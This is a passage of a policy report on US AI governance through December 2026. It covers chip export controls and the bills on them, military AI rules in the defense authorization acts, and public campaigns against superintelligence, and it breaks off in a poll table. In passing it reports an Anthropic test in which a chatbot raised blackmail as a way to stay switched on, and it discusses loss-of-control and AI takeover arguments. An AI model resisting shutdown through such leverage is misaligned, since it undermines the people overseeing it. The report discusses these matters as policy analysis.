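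The government measures significance by total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold is 12 million, or about 760 H200s. That many chips would need more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations, so the rule covers data centers far too small for frontier training, including many that only run finished models for customers. Operators must combine the totals for sites they have linked to work as one, so they cannot avoid the threshold by reporting a large cluster as several small ones.

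BIS also began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Data centers with an American parent are exempt, but exporters must report those sales. The government will learn from these reports where many chips are, which would help with verification, although it adopted the rule to slow China. In the same document, BIS formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule, including the license requirement for model weights.

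The weak point of the remote-access rule is the word "know". Nvidia sells mostly to computer manufacturers, which sell to data centers, which rent to customers who may be renting on behalf of someone else. When Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked Huang about this at a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang answered that the end users are "not my customers" and that identifying them is a real problem (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He is probably right that the problem is hard, although he has a commercial interest in saying so.

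### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

Chinese developers provide some of the best evidence that the controls have slowed them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. *The Business Times* reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas data centers.

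These statements need some caution because a founder may prefer to blame American rules for a weak product, and anonymous sources at a company may hope to influence the rules. There is less reason to doubt DeepSeek's admission about computing power, which appeared in a technical report and had no obvious benefit for the company.

The controls have not kept China out of frontier AI. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having trained the underlying model on about 2,000 H800s, a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. R1 therefore mostly showed how much a skilled team could do with chips bought before the rules tightened, though some commentators concluded that the controls had failed altogether. Chinese companies have since released models that CAISI considered important enough to test, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.

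Smuggling makes the controls' effect harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. The range is too wide to say with much confidence how many chips the controls kept out. At the December hearing, Huang said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it suspected of diverting them.

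The controls seem to have delayed Chinese developers, but nobody has measured the delay well. The controls have also always had a large gap. Chinese companies could rent chips abroad until November 2026, and for most of 2026 they could apply to buy H200s directly.

### The GAIN AI Act and its successors

Members of Congress wanted tighter rules than the administration did, and in 2025 they tried to add them to the annual defense authorization act. Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Elizabeth Warren (D-Massachusetts) sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other adversaries. The Senate included it in the defense bill it passed in October by 77 votes to 20, though that vote was on the whole bill, not just the chip rules. Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House support, and congressional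 leaders left it out of the final act that December.

Its supporters responded with stronger bills. Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, and his committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. That month the House also voted 369 to 22 for a separate bill that would let officials control remote access to chips.

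By December 2026, Banks was championing the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting, the version under negotiation would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access, using language that Senator Dave McCormick supports, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.

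The 30-day review may be weaker than it sounds. Congress has a similar power over arms sales, but a president can veto a resolution blocking a sale, and Congress has never stopped one this way. The ban on Blackwell chips would matter more, since a president could not lift it alone.

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, led a House version. According to Faisal, the bill would require the Commerce Department to write rules for tracking advanced chips after export, either by checking their location or by monitoring inventories. In the AI Action Plan, the White House only told officials to "explore" this idea. The bill's sponsors want to catch smugglers, but it would also do more for verification than any other chip bill.

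On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. Huang conceded at the hearing that some customers and countries might refuse it. A legal requirement would also cover Nvidia's competitors, and Nvidia could not drop it when business was slow.

The MATCH Act, which also has sponsors from both parties, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as the Netherlands' ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules. The machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so limits on servicing would affect equipment already in use. Negotiators softened this part of the bill, so that companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not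 face an outright ban. ASML expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue this year, and the Dutch government may dislike a deadline set in Washington.

The MATCH Act serves the first aim directly, because it would make it harder for China to replace American chips with its own. It may also help the second. Verifying limits by tracking chips works only while a few companies make nearly all of them. If China built a large chip industry outside the system, inspectors could track only some of the chips.

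| Measure | Slowing China | Verifying limits on AI | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Yes, by capping sales to third countries | Partly, through records of large purchases | Mostly rescinded |
| License requirement for the H20 | Yes | No | Relaxed after three months |
| Permission to sell the H200 | Works against it | No | In force, but Nvidia had stopped shipping |
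| Remote-access rule | Yes | Partly, through licenses and sales reports | In force |
| GAIN AI Act | Yes, modestly | No | Left out of the previous defense act |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Yes | No | Expected in the 2027 defense act |
| Chip Security Act | Yes, by exposing smuggling | Yes | Expected in the 2027 defense act |
| MATCH Act | Yes | Indirectly, by keeping supply concentrated | Expected in the 2027 defense act |

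### The 2027 defense bill

In July 2026 senators moved to add the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts to their defense bill for fiscal year 2027. The Chinese embassy in Washington warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to industry and told the United States to stop "weaponising" trade and technology (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Nvidia and AMD again tried to get the provisions removed or weakened. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reported in late September that both companies were lobbying the administration. Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, that month, and Senate Democrats publicly pressed Trump on export controls, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Warren wanted Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations.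 In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued that the chip measures should be left out because they would harm the American chip industry.

The Megaspeed affair made that position harder to defend. By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach all three bills and needed only the approval of Senator Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that he signaled his support for the first time on 3 December. He then opened the hearing with Huang. Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and now claimed to support it.

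Congress had not voted on a final defense bill by 5 December. Leaders could still change the text, as they did with the GAIN AI Act at about the same point a year earlier, and Trump would have to sign the result. A veto would be awkward for him because he would be rejecting the year's entire defense policy to protect sales that Nvidia says it has already stopped.

### How far the bipartisan agreement goes

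People who follow AI policy often describe chip controls as the one bipartisan tool for governing frontier AI that survived the change of administration, and this is largely accurate of Congress. The committee and floor votes of January 2026 were lopsided, and Scott and Warren, who disagree about most things, made similar complaints in their opening statements at the December hearing. Scott tells anyone looking for bipartisanship in a broken political environment that they have found it (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

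The White House has been much less steady. Biden's officials tightened the controls repeatedly from 2022 to January 2025. Trump's officials withdrew one rule, blocked one chip and then released it, approved a better chip, and then restricted remote access to chips of all kinds. A White House spokesman told Mollman and Feldman that the administration "has been very consistent", which is hard to reconcile with this record. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department helped write the November rule, still said afterwards that sales of older chips needed no further restrictions.

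Some of this wavering reflects a disagreement about how to beat China. Huang argues that older American chips should compete abroad when the government allows it. On this view, Chinese developers who depend on Nvidia will not build up its Chinese competitors, and the United States will keep some influence over those developers. Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called Huang's position "totally unacceptable". The administration could cite its action plan in support of either side, since the plan's goals included both spreading American technology around the world and keeping advanced chips from adversaries.

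The claim is weaker on "governing frontier AI", because none of the measures requires OpenAI, Google or Anthropic to test a model, report a training run or slow down. At the hearing, Warren distinguished chip controls from domestic regulation. She said she would fight in the next Congress to rein in AI development, but that no American she had met, whatever their view of AI regulation, wanted the Chinese military to use American AI. Much of the support for chip controls therefore comes from people who would not necessarily vote for any limit on AI development at home.

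The administration's 2025 shift mainly made enforcement of the chip export controls less predictable. The controls and the agreement behind them predated it. If Congress passes the three bills, part of the policy will no longer depend on one person's approval, which no one has achieved for frontier AI testing or reporting.

### The argument that controls feed a race

Some people who want limits on frontier AI think chip controls do more harm than good. They point out that American companies build most of the strongest models and that loss of control could begin in an American data center. Chip controls do not reduce that risk, and the GAIN AI Act might have increased it slightly by sending more chips to American developers. Politicians who defend the controls usually describe AI as a race, which makes any limit at home seem to help China. Scott, for example, said that losing "is not an option".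 The controls may also convince Chinese leaders that an American proposal for joint limits is a trick to keep them behind.

The usual reply is that a lead gives American developers time to be careful. A company can spend three extra months testing a dangerous model without losing its position if the best Chinese models are a year behind, but it will feel that it can't if they are only a month behind. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a version of this argument in January 2026, writing that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer to build AI more carefully. Export controls also reduce the risk from Chinese models themselves, which matters if one could escape its developer's control or if the company publishes its weights for anyone to modify.

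This reply depends on someone using the lead for safety work. No federal rule requires that, and an American company a year ahead of DeepSeek may be only a few weeks ahead of another American company. The closer rival probably influences its release date more. So the argument is fairly weak on its own, but much stronger if the United States also adopts limits at home.

The case for location checks does not depend on keeping a lead, because governments could use the same technology to verify a limit that applied to everyone. The technology would take years to develop and install, which is a reason to start before any agreement exists. But the way the United States introduces it could affect whether China accepts it. When Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia about the H20 in July 2025, they cited American proposals to put tracking in exported chips. The Chip Security Act would track only chips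 that go abroad. A government that hoped to use these checks in a treaty would eventually have to let foreigners verify the chips in its own data centers too, and none of the three bills headed for the defense act provides for this.

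## Military AI rules in the annual defense bills

Members of Congress attach chip controls and other AI measures to the defense authorization act because it is likely to pass. The act also suits military AI rules because it is the main law through which Congress supervises the Pentagon. After 2025, members turned to it to try to limit how the Pentagon uses AI.

### Why members use the defense bill

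Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year since 1961, while most other bills never get a vote. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that lawmakers have long used the act for major policies. The American program to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons began as a proposed amendment to one of these bills. Basumallik and colleagues expected the 2027 bill to attract even more AI proposals than the one before, because few other bills were likely to move in an election year.

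The armed services committees write the bill. Their members and staff work on weapons policy all year, receive classified briefings, and can penalize officials who ignore them. The Senate committee's 2027 text, for instance, limits travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees much of both chambers' bills as an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

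The act can also turn Pentagon policy into law. If Congress did this with the senior review in Directive 3000.09, a deputy defense secretary could not drop the review and the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could not waive it.

### From committee text to signature

Work on each bill starts early in the year, when members of Congress and outside groups send in proposals. In *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (March 2026), With Honor, a group that supports veterans in Congress, proposed making the Pentagon's chief AI officer responsible for addressing threats from artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

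Each committee then amends and approves its own draft. The House committee dealt with about 900 amendments in 14 hours on 4 June 2026 and approved the result by 44 votes to 12, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The full House and the full Senate can make further changes before negotiators from both chambers settle on one text, in a formal conference or private talks. If the Senate has not passed its own version, the negotiators can work from the Senate committee's draft. Both chambers then vote on the agreed text, normally without a chance to amend it, and send it to the president. The act authorizes programs and sets rules, but Congress provides the money in separate laws.

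A controversial measure is most at risk during the negotiations, because a few leaders can drop it without a public vote. In December 2025, they dropped both the preemption of state AI laws and the GAIN AI Act on chip sales this way. The process is also fast. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that negotiators released the compromise text for fiscal year 2026 on Sunday, 7 December. The House passed it that week, and Trump signed it on 18 December, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

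### What the 2026 act requires

The act contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Many promote its use. Section 1534, for example, sets up a task force on isolated computing environments where staff can try out AI tools safely. The provisions that concern risk mostly require the Pentagon to conduct studies, write frameworks or report its actions to Congress.

Section 1535 creates the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must forecast how advanced AI, including AGI, will develop and assess how adversaries may use it. It must also write a policy for evaluating and governing such systems, with guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision-making" and prevent misuse. Congress passed these requirements five months after the White House published an action plan that did not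 mention loss of control.

The steering committee may have little effect. It has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. The Pentagon had to establish it by 1 April 2026, but Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign of it by the end of June. The act did not require an announcement. Senator Jim Banks, who has led the campaign for chip controls, wrote to Hegseth in March to ask for a briefing on the plans. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and then has 11 months to put its findings into practice before it closes.

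Section 1061 extends the Pentagon's duty to report changes to Directive 3000.09 so that it also covers waivers. The Pentagon must now notify the defense committees within 30 days of granting one. The notice must include a description of the weapon, the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and it does not have to be made public. The Pentagon does not have to tell Congress if a waiver lasts longer than expected, though Basumallik and colleagues would like to require it to.

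Under section 1533, a team from across the department must write a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027 and use it on all "major" systems by January 2028. But Hegseth has ordered that new commercial models be put into military use within 30 days of their release, so the Pentagon could adopt several generations of models before it has an agreed way to assess one. The definition of "major" is also a problem because it covers only systems with at least 500 users a year. A model that helps a few dozen officers choose targets could be far more dangerous than a chatbot with a million users, but this section would not require the Pentagon to assess it.

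Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write security standards for its AI suppliers, covering dangers such as insider threats and tampering with training data. The Pentagon must weigh the benefit to national security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Hegseth had already given his view of that trade-off in general terms in his January strategy, so the defense committees may have to press for a serious analysis.

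None of the five provisions that Basumallik and colleagues single out deals with nuclear command. The fiscal year 2025 act, passed under Biden, had declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. A statement of policy expresses Congress's view to officials but is much weaker than a prohibition.

Americans for Responsible Innovation counted several of the 2026 provisions as wins and praised a move from abstract principles to "concrete implementation mechanisms". The praise is fair, but nothing in these provisions stops the Pentagon from fielding a weapon.

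### The Senate committee text of June 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its fiscal year 2027 bill, which it approved 18 to 9 on 10 June 2026 (Breaking Defense, 2026). Section 1647 of the bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would add a permanent section on autonomous weapons to title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces.

It opens with a policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable", with appropriate human oversight. The defense secretary would have to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase from Directive 3000.09, and that they consistently monitor deployed weapons. Operators would have to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended or illegal ways.

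The committee tried to make "appropriate" more specific by sorting weapons into two levels. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to human life or safety if it fails to work as designed, and a Level 2 weapon poses moderate to high risk. These definitions describe how much harm a failure could do, not how closely a person must supervise the weapon. Almost any weapon that fires at people would presumably be Level 2, so the levels will not settle the hardest cases, such as a swarm of drones searching for scattered tanks.

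The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes other, more specific requirements. Weapons would need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and would have to record their target data and the logic of their choices. Recording the logic may be difficult because engineers can log everything that goes into and comes out of a neural network but often can't say why it selected one target over another.

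The text would write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to ensure that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Hegseth cut that office's staff by about half in 2025, so it would have fewer people to do more work unless Congress also restored the money. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of incidents, including failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

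The Senate committee's text would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This would be harder to cancel than Biden's rule on nuclear decisions, which Trump had apparently rescinded five days earlier. But it is narrower, because Biden's rule covered the steps that inform a president's decision. Under the Senate text, AI could still analyze warning data or recommend a response.

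Several other sections deal with general-purpose AI. One is about using AI agents "at scale and speed", but the next requires binding security standards for them by December 2027. The bill defines agents as systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with limited human intervention. The standards would have to cover what agents may do and how staff should detect, contain and recover from unauthorized actions. People who worry about loss of control have asked for rules of this kind, which would apply here to one of the world's largest buyers of AI.

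In the bill, the committee asks for yearly figures on how many people use GenAI.mil and how long their prompts are, and for a study of whether AI is eroding soldiers' skills. The bill would also create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, which the committee proposed more than three months before Hegseth announced his own version.

### Where the language came from

Democrats wrote most of it. Senators Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the committee's senior Democrat, and Chris Coons of Delaware introduced a bill on 8 June, two days before the committee finished its work. According to the Arms Control Association, the Republican majority agreed to include that bill's language in the committee's draft, along with substantial parts of a bill by two other Democrats, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia.

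The instruction to "maximize" AI seems to have come from Democrats, rather than being a condition Republicans set for accepting the rest. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which appears from its date and subject to be the Coons-Reed bill, gives "maximizing autonomy and artificial intelligence systems" as its first purpose. Reed and Coons may have put it there to attract Republican votes, or because they, like many Democrats who work on defense, want a military that uses more AI under firmer rules.

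Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), supplied the concept of "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. It defines this as a commander's or operator's ability to understand the setting in which a weapon works, to supervise or stop it, and to ensure that it complies with the law. The director of the testing office would have had to certify any weapon that can choose and attack targets without supervision before the Pentagon fielded it. Testers would first have had to attack the weapon with jamming and false signals, and they would have had to test it again after any significant software update. Unlike the directive, the bill would have given a veto to an official outside the buying process.

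Kelly's incident repository would follow the model of aviation safety reporting, in which pilots report close calls so that others can learn from them. Operators would have to report cases where a weapon selected a target its commander did not intend, even if the weapon never fired. Such near misses are probably much more common than wrongful strikes, so reporting them could reveal a fault before it killed anyone. The bill would also protect operators who reported doubts about a weapon. Kelly exempted systems that defend against incoming threats and have human supervision built into their design.

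Three other Democratic senators, including Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, offered bills at about the same time. Adam Schiff of California proposed design and safety requirements in the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). His bill also covers semi-autonomous weapons, most of which do not go through the directive's senior review. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting. The nuclear launch ban dates to a 2023 bill by three Democrats and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican.

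### The House text and the negotiations

The House committee's lighter approach would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including Directive 3000.09, and specify what the update must contain. The main item is a set of "requirements to preserve existing human command responsibility for the use of force", with procedures for identifying who authorizes, supervises and ends an attack, which would at least make it harder for those involved to blame the software for a mistake.

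Trump had also ordered an update in NSPM-11, so by the summer there were three plans for changing the same directive:

| | NSPM-11 | House committee text | Senate committee text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The Pentagon | The Pentagon, with contents set by Congress | Congress |
| Timing | 90 days, then a yearly review | One year after the act becomes law | Part of the act itself |
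| Human role | AI must "respect the chain of command" | Named people answer for each use of force | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", with means to intervene |
| Who could weaken them later | The president or the Pentagon | The Pentagon, within limits | Congress |

Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, offered a stricter House proposal in an amendment submitted in June to the House Rules Committee (2026), which decides what the full House may vote on. It would have barred the Pentagon from spending money on AI for domestic surveillance that would require a warrant if police did it, or on any advanced system that the defense secretary had found to pose "an unacceptable risk to human control". The surveillance ban resembles one of the two limits that Anthropic had tried to keep. The ban on risky systems would have addressed loss of control directly in defense law, though it relied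 on Hegseth or a successor to make the finding.

By mid-October, the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate had only its committee's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Senators had sought to add an antitrust exemption for AI, according to a September report (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Such an exemption could matter for frontier AI because rival companies that agreed to slow down together might otherwise be sued for collusion.

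Congress had not voted on a final bill by 5 December, and the autonomous weapons rules were still unsettled. Both committees wanted some provision on the subject, so an instruction to update the directive seems likely to survive in some form. The detailed Senate rules are more likely to be dropped. House negotiators could argue that their own version achieves the same purpose with less interference, and Congress could drop the Senate rules without anyone voting openly against human judgment. The nuclear ban has the best chance of surviving because it is short and does not take away anything the Pentagon says it wants.

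### Too permissive, or too rigid

Some critics think the Senate text concedes too much. The Arms Control Association says it largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. The text leaves out Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. In October the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still asking negotiators for "robust guardrails", in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

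The text also has many qualifiers. Weapons must meet its design requirements only "to the maximum extent practicable", and operators must be able to supervise an attack only "when appropriate given system design". The supervision requirement would be weakest for the weapons that worry people most, because a manufacturer could design a weapon that nobody can supervise after launch and then argue that supervision was not appropriate for that design.

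The same qualifiers address the concern that the rules would burden commanders. A drone can't obey an order to stop if the enemy is jamming its radio, so requiring that an operator always be able to intervene could ban autonomous weapons where armed forces most want them. Detailed records and repeated testing also take time, and an army at war may want to change its drones' software every few weeks.

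Basumallik and colleagues support writing at least parts of the directive into law but share some of this concern. They warn that detailed rules could be too rigid or become outdated, and suggest letting them expire after a year or two so that Congress has to review them. They also note that the Senate text does not say what happens to the directive's waiver for urgent military need. The law may be less binding than it appears if the waiver survives, but ending it would remove an exception commanders have had for years. Field finds the Senate bill more rigid in places than the House bill, which she calls pro-industry.

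The qualifiers would be easier to defend if someone outside the chain of command judged when they applied, as Kelly's certification rule would have required. An expiry date seems a poor substitute, because a hostile or distracted Congress could let the rules lapse.

### Whether adoption made rules easier to pass

The timing suggests that the military's faster adoption of AI helped prompt these proposals. Hegseth's strategy appeared in January 2026, the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in February, and by mid-June at least five Democratic proposals on military AI were before the Senate. These events gave members who had never thought much about Directive 3000.09 a reason to care what it said. Anthropic's defeat also showed them that they could not rely on a company's terms to limit military use of AI.

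But Congress was moving in this direction before Trump returned to office. Section 1061 builds on the notice and reporting duties that Congress imposed under Biden, and might well have passed under any president. The attempt to regulate the weapons themselves was new in 2026.

In the same year that a Republican-led committee approved a legal duty of human judgment, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a binding international one. One explanation is that a domestic law avoids the administration's objections to a treaty, since it gives the UN no power and Congress can amend it every December if it works badly. The Senate committee also asked for less than Guterres, who wanted prohibitions. It told the Pentagon to use as much autonomy as practicable, and to do so carefully.

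It has become easier to get military AI rules into a bill, but by early December 2026 the only ones enacted were requirements to study and report. If negotiators drop the Senate language, its supporters can try again in 2027, when Democrats will lead both armed services committees. By then the Pentagon may have rewritten the directive to its liking, and supporters would have to decide whether it is still worth making permanent.

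## Public campaigns against superintelligence

By December 2026 Congress had passed no law that limited how companies train frontier models. Several advocacy groups had long since stopped expecting one unless voters demanded it. Their main concern is superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability at almost all intellectual tasks. They think its developers would lose control of it and humanity might not survive, so they want governments to ban it until someone knows how to build it safely.

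### Why the groups turned to the public

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organization in Berkeley, California, spent most of its first two decades on technical research into making advanced AI safe. In 2023 it began to put policy and communications first. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the change in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. He thought researchers were very unlikely to solve the technical problem in time to prevent human extinction. But ChatGPT had made many people, including policymakers, more willing to discuss the danger, so he saw a better chance that governments would act.

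In May 2024 MIRI said its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It expected ordinary legislative bargaining to leave most safety bills "ground down into ineffective compromises", which is roughly what happened to New York's RAISE Act a year and a half later. MIRI thought politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they came to believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. It therefore chose to be blunt, even if officials stopped inviting it to meetings for a while. It also wanted to reach the public, because elected politicians like to please their constituents.

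PauseAI, a volunteer network founded in 2023, thinks officials have heard enough good arguments but lack a reason to act on them. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes describe meeting Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with them but asked for more public support. They want to build a group of voters large enough for politicians to notice. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* sets an international treaty as the goal and relies on protests to attract members and on volunteers to lobby their own representatives. After the 2024 election, PauseAI US, a separate organization, said its next actions would be the same whoever was in office.

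ControlAI, a British nonprofit, began by writing to every lawmaker in the UK Parliament. The group says that when it started, "virtually no one" was talking to lawmakers directly about extinction (ControlAI, 2026). It counts its results from December 2024, the month before Trump took office, and expanded to the United States in mid-2025.

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, which did not happen. It started a new campaign in October 2025. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, told TIME that "time is running out" because superintelligence might be only one or two years away. His concern was the speed of AI progress rather than the change of administration. He thought only a "widespread realization among society at all its levels" was likely to stop AI companies.

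FLI's next campaign was more political. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, announced that FLI could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. He presented the campaign as an answer to the technology industry's election spending and said Trump's own voters worried about their leaders' ties to big technology companies.

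MIRI and PauseAI had changed course well before the 2025 policy shift, and ControlAI shortly before it. FLI acted afterward but gave other reasons. The shift probably still made public campaigning more attractive. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade persuading elite institutions to take the risk of extinction seriously, and had helped people who shared that concern get into AI companies, think tanks and the federal government. Persuading elites works best when the officials in charge are willing to listen.

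### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was also "strong public buy-in".

FLI kept the text short so that people with very different politics could sign it. It did not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or whether public buy-in means a vote, a law or favorable polling. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Nate Soares, MIRI's president, supported the statement, though he would have written a different one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the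 usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The prohibition would indeed end once developers met the conditions, but they might never meet them.

More than 700 people had signed when FLI announced the statement. They included Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, who was Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. The signatories also included Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia; the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; two evangelical leaders; Prince Harry; and one OpenAI employee.

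The statement's website showed 71,390 signatures in July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. By October, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed 134,015 on its *Artificial Intelligence* page. Signatures may have nearly doubled in three months, or FLI may have started counting other petitions. Although either total is small for a national political movement, it is large for a statement about a technology that nobody has built.

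### The book, the marches and the lobbying

MIRI had planned "a short, powerful book for general audiences" since 2024. Soares and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a bestseller. They argue that engineers train a modern AI until it behaves well without designing its goals, so the engineers cannot be sure what it is pursuing. In their view, a superintelligence with even slightly wrong goals would have reasons to take resources that people need to live, and people could not stop it. They conclude that governments should agree on a worldwide ban, since a ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue.

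The website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* invites readers to pledge to join a march in Washington. Its page *March to Stop Superintelligence* explains that the organizers will schedule the march only if they get 100,000 pledges, because a small one "can send the wrong message". *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a 2026 essay, reports that only a little over 1,000 people had pledged.

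The marches were small. In February 2026 about 300 people walked past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies. PauseAI UK calls this the largest protest ever held solely about the risks of AI. Half of the marchers came with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the harms AI already does. Coinlive's *San Francisco Streets Become A Stage For AI Opposition* reported that about 200 people marched in San Francisco that spring.

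Online video has reached far more people. ControlAI's own YouTube channel got about 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while one video it paid another creator to make with it got 1.6 million. FLI planned to spend $100,000 a month on similar work. Video creators can be tempted to sensationalize. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, described one that got few views at first, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. It covered a test in which Anthropic's chatbot raised the possibility of blackmail as a way to stay switched on. Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

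ControlAI has the most detailed lobbying figures. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 congressional offices in Washington. About half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign, and more than 110 had done so by then. One of these lawmakers proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to recognize superintelligence as a threat to national security. People have also used ControlAI's website to send elected officials more than 195,000 messages asking for a ban.

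ControlAI's meetings with lawmakers seem to matter more than its subscribers' emails. An outside assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British subscribers won the campaign between five and ten supporters in Parliament. Most of the other supporters came from ControlAI's own briefings. This counts against the theory that officials mainly need to hear from voters, though emails may make a lawmaker readier to accept a briefing. Supporting a campaign is also much easier for a lawmaker than voting for a ban that would drive away investment.

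### What polls show

Most polls find Americans wary of AI, but they measure different things. The Future of Life Institute released one poll with its 2025 statement and another, *New Poll* (2026), with a declaration of "pro-human" principles. Reuters/Ipsos and the Pew Research Center, which were not campaigning for a ban, asked about worries closer to daily life.

| Poll | Sample | What people answered | Result |
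|---|---|---|---|
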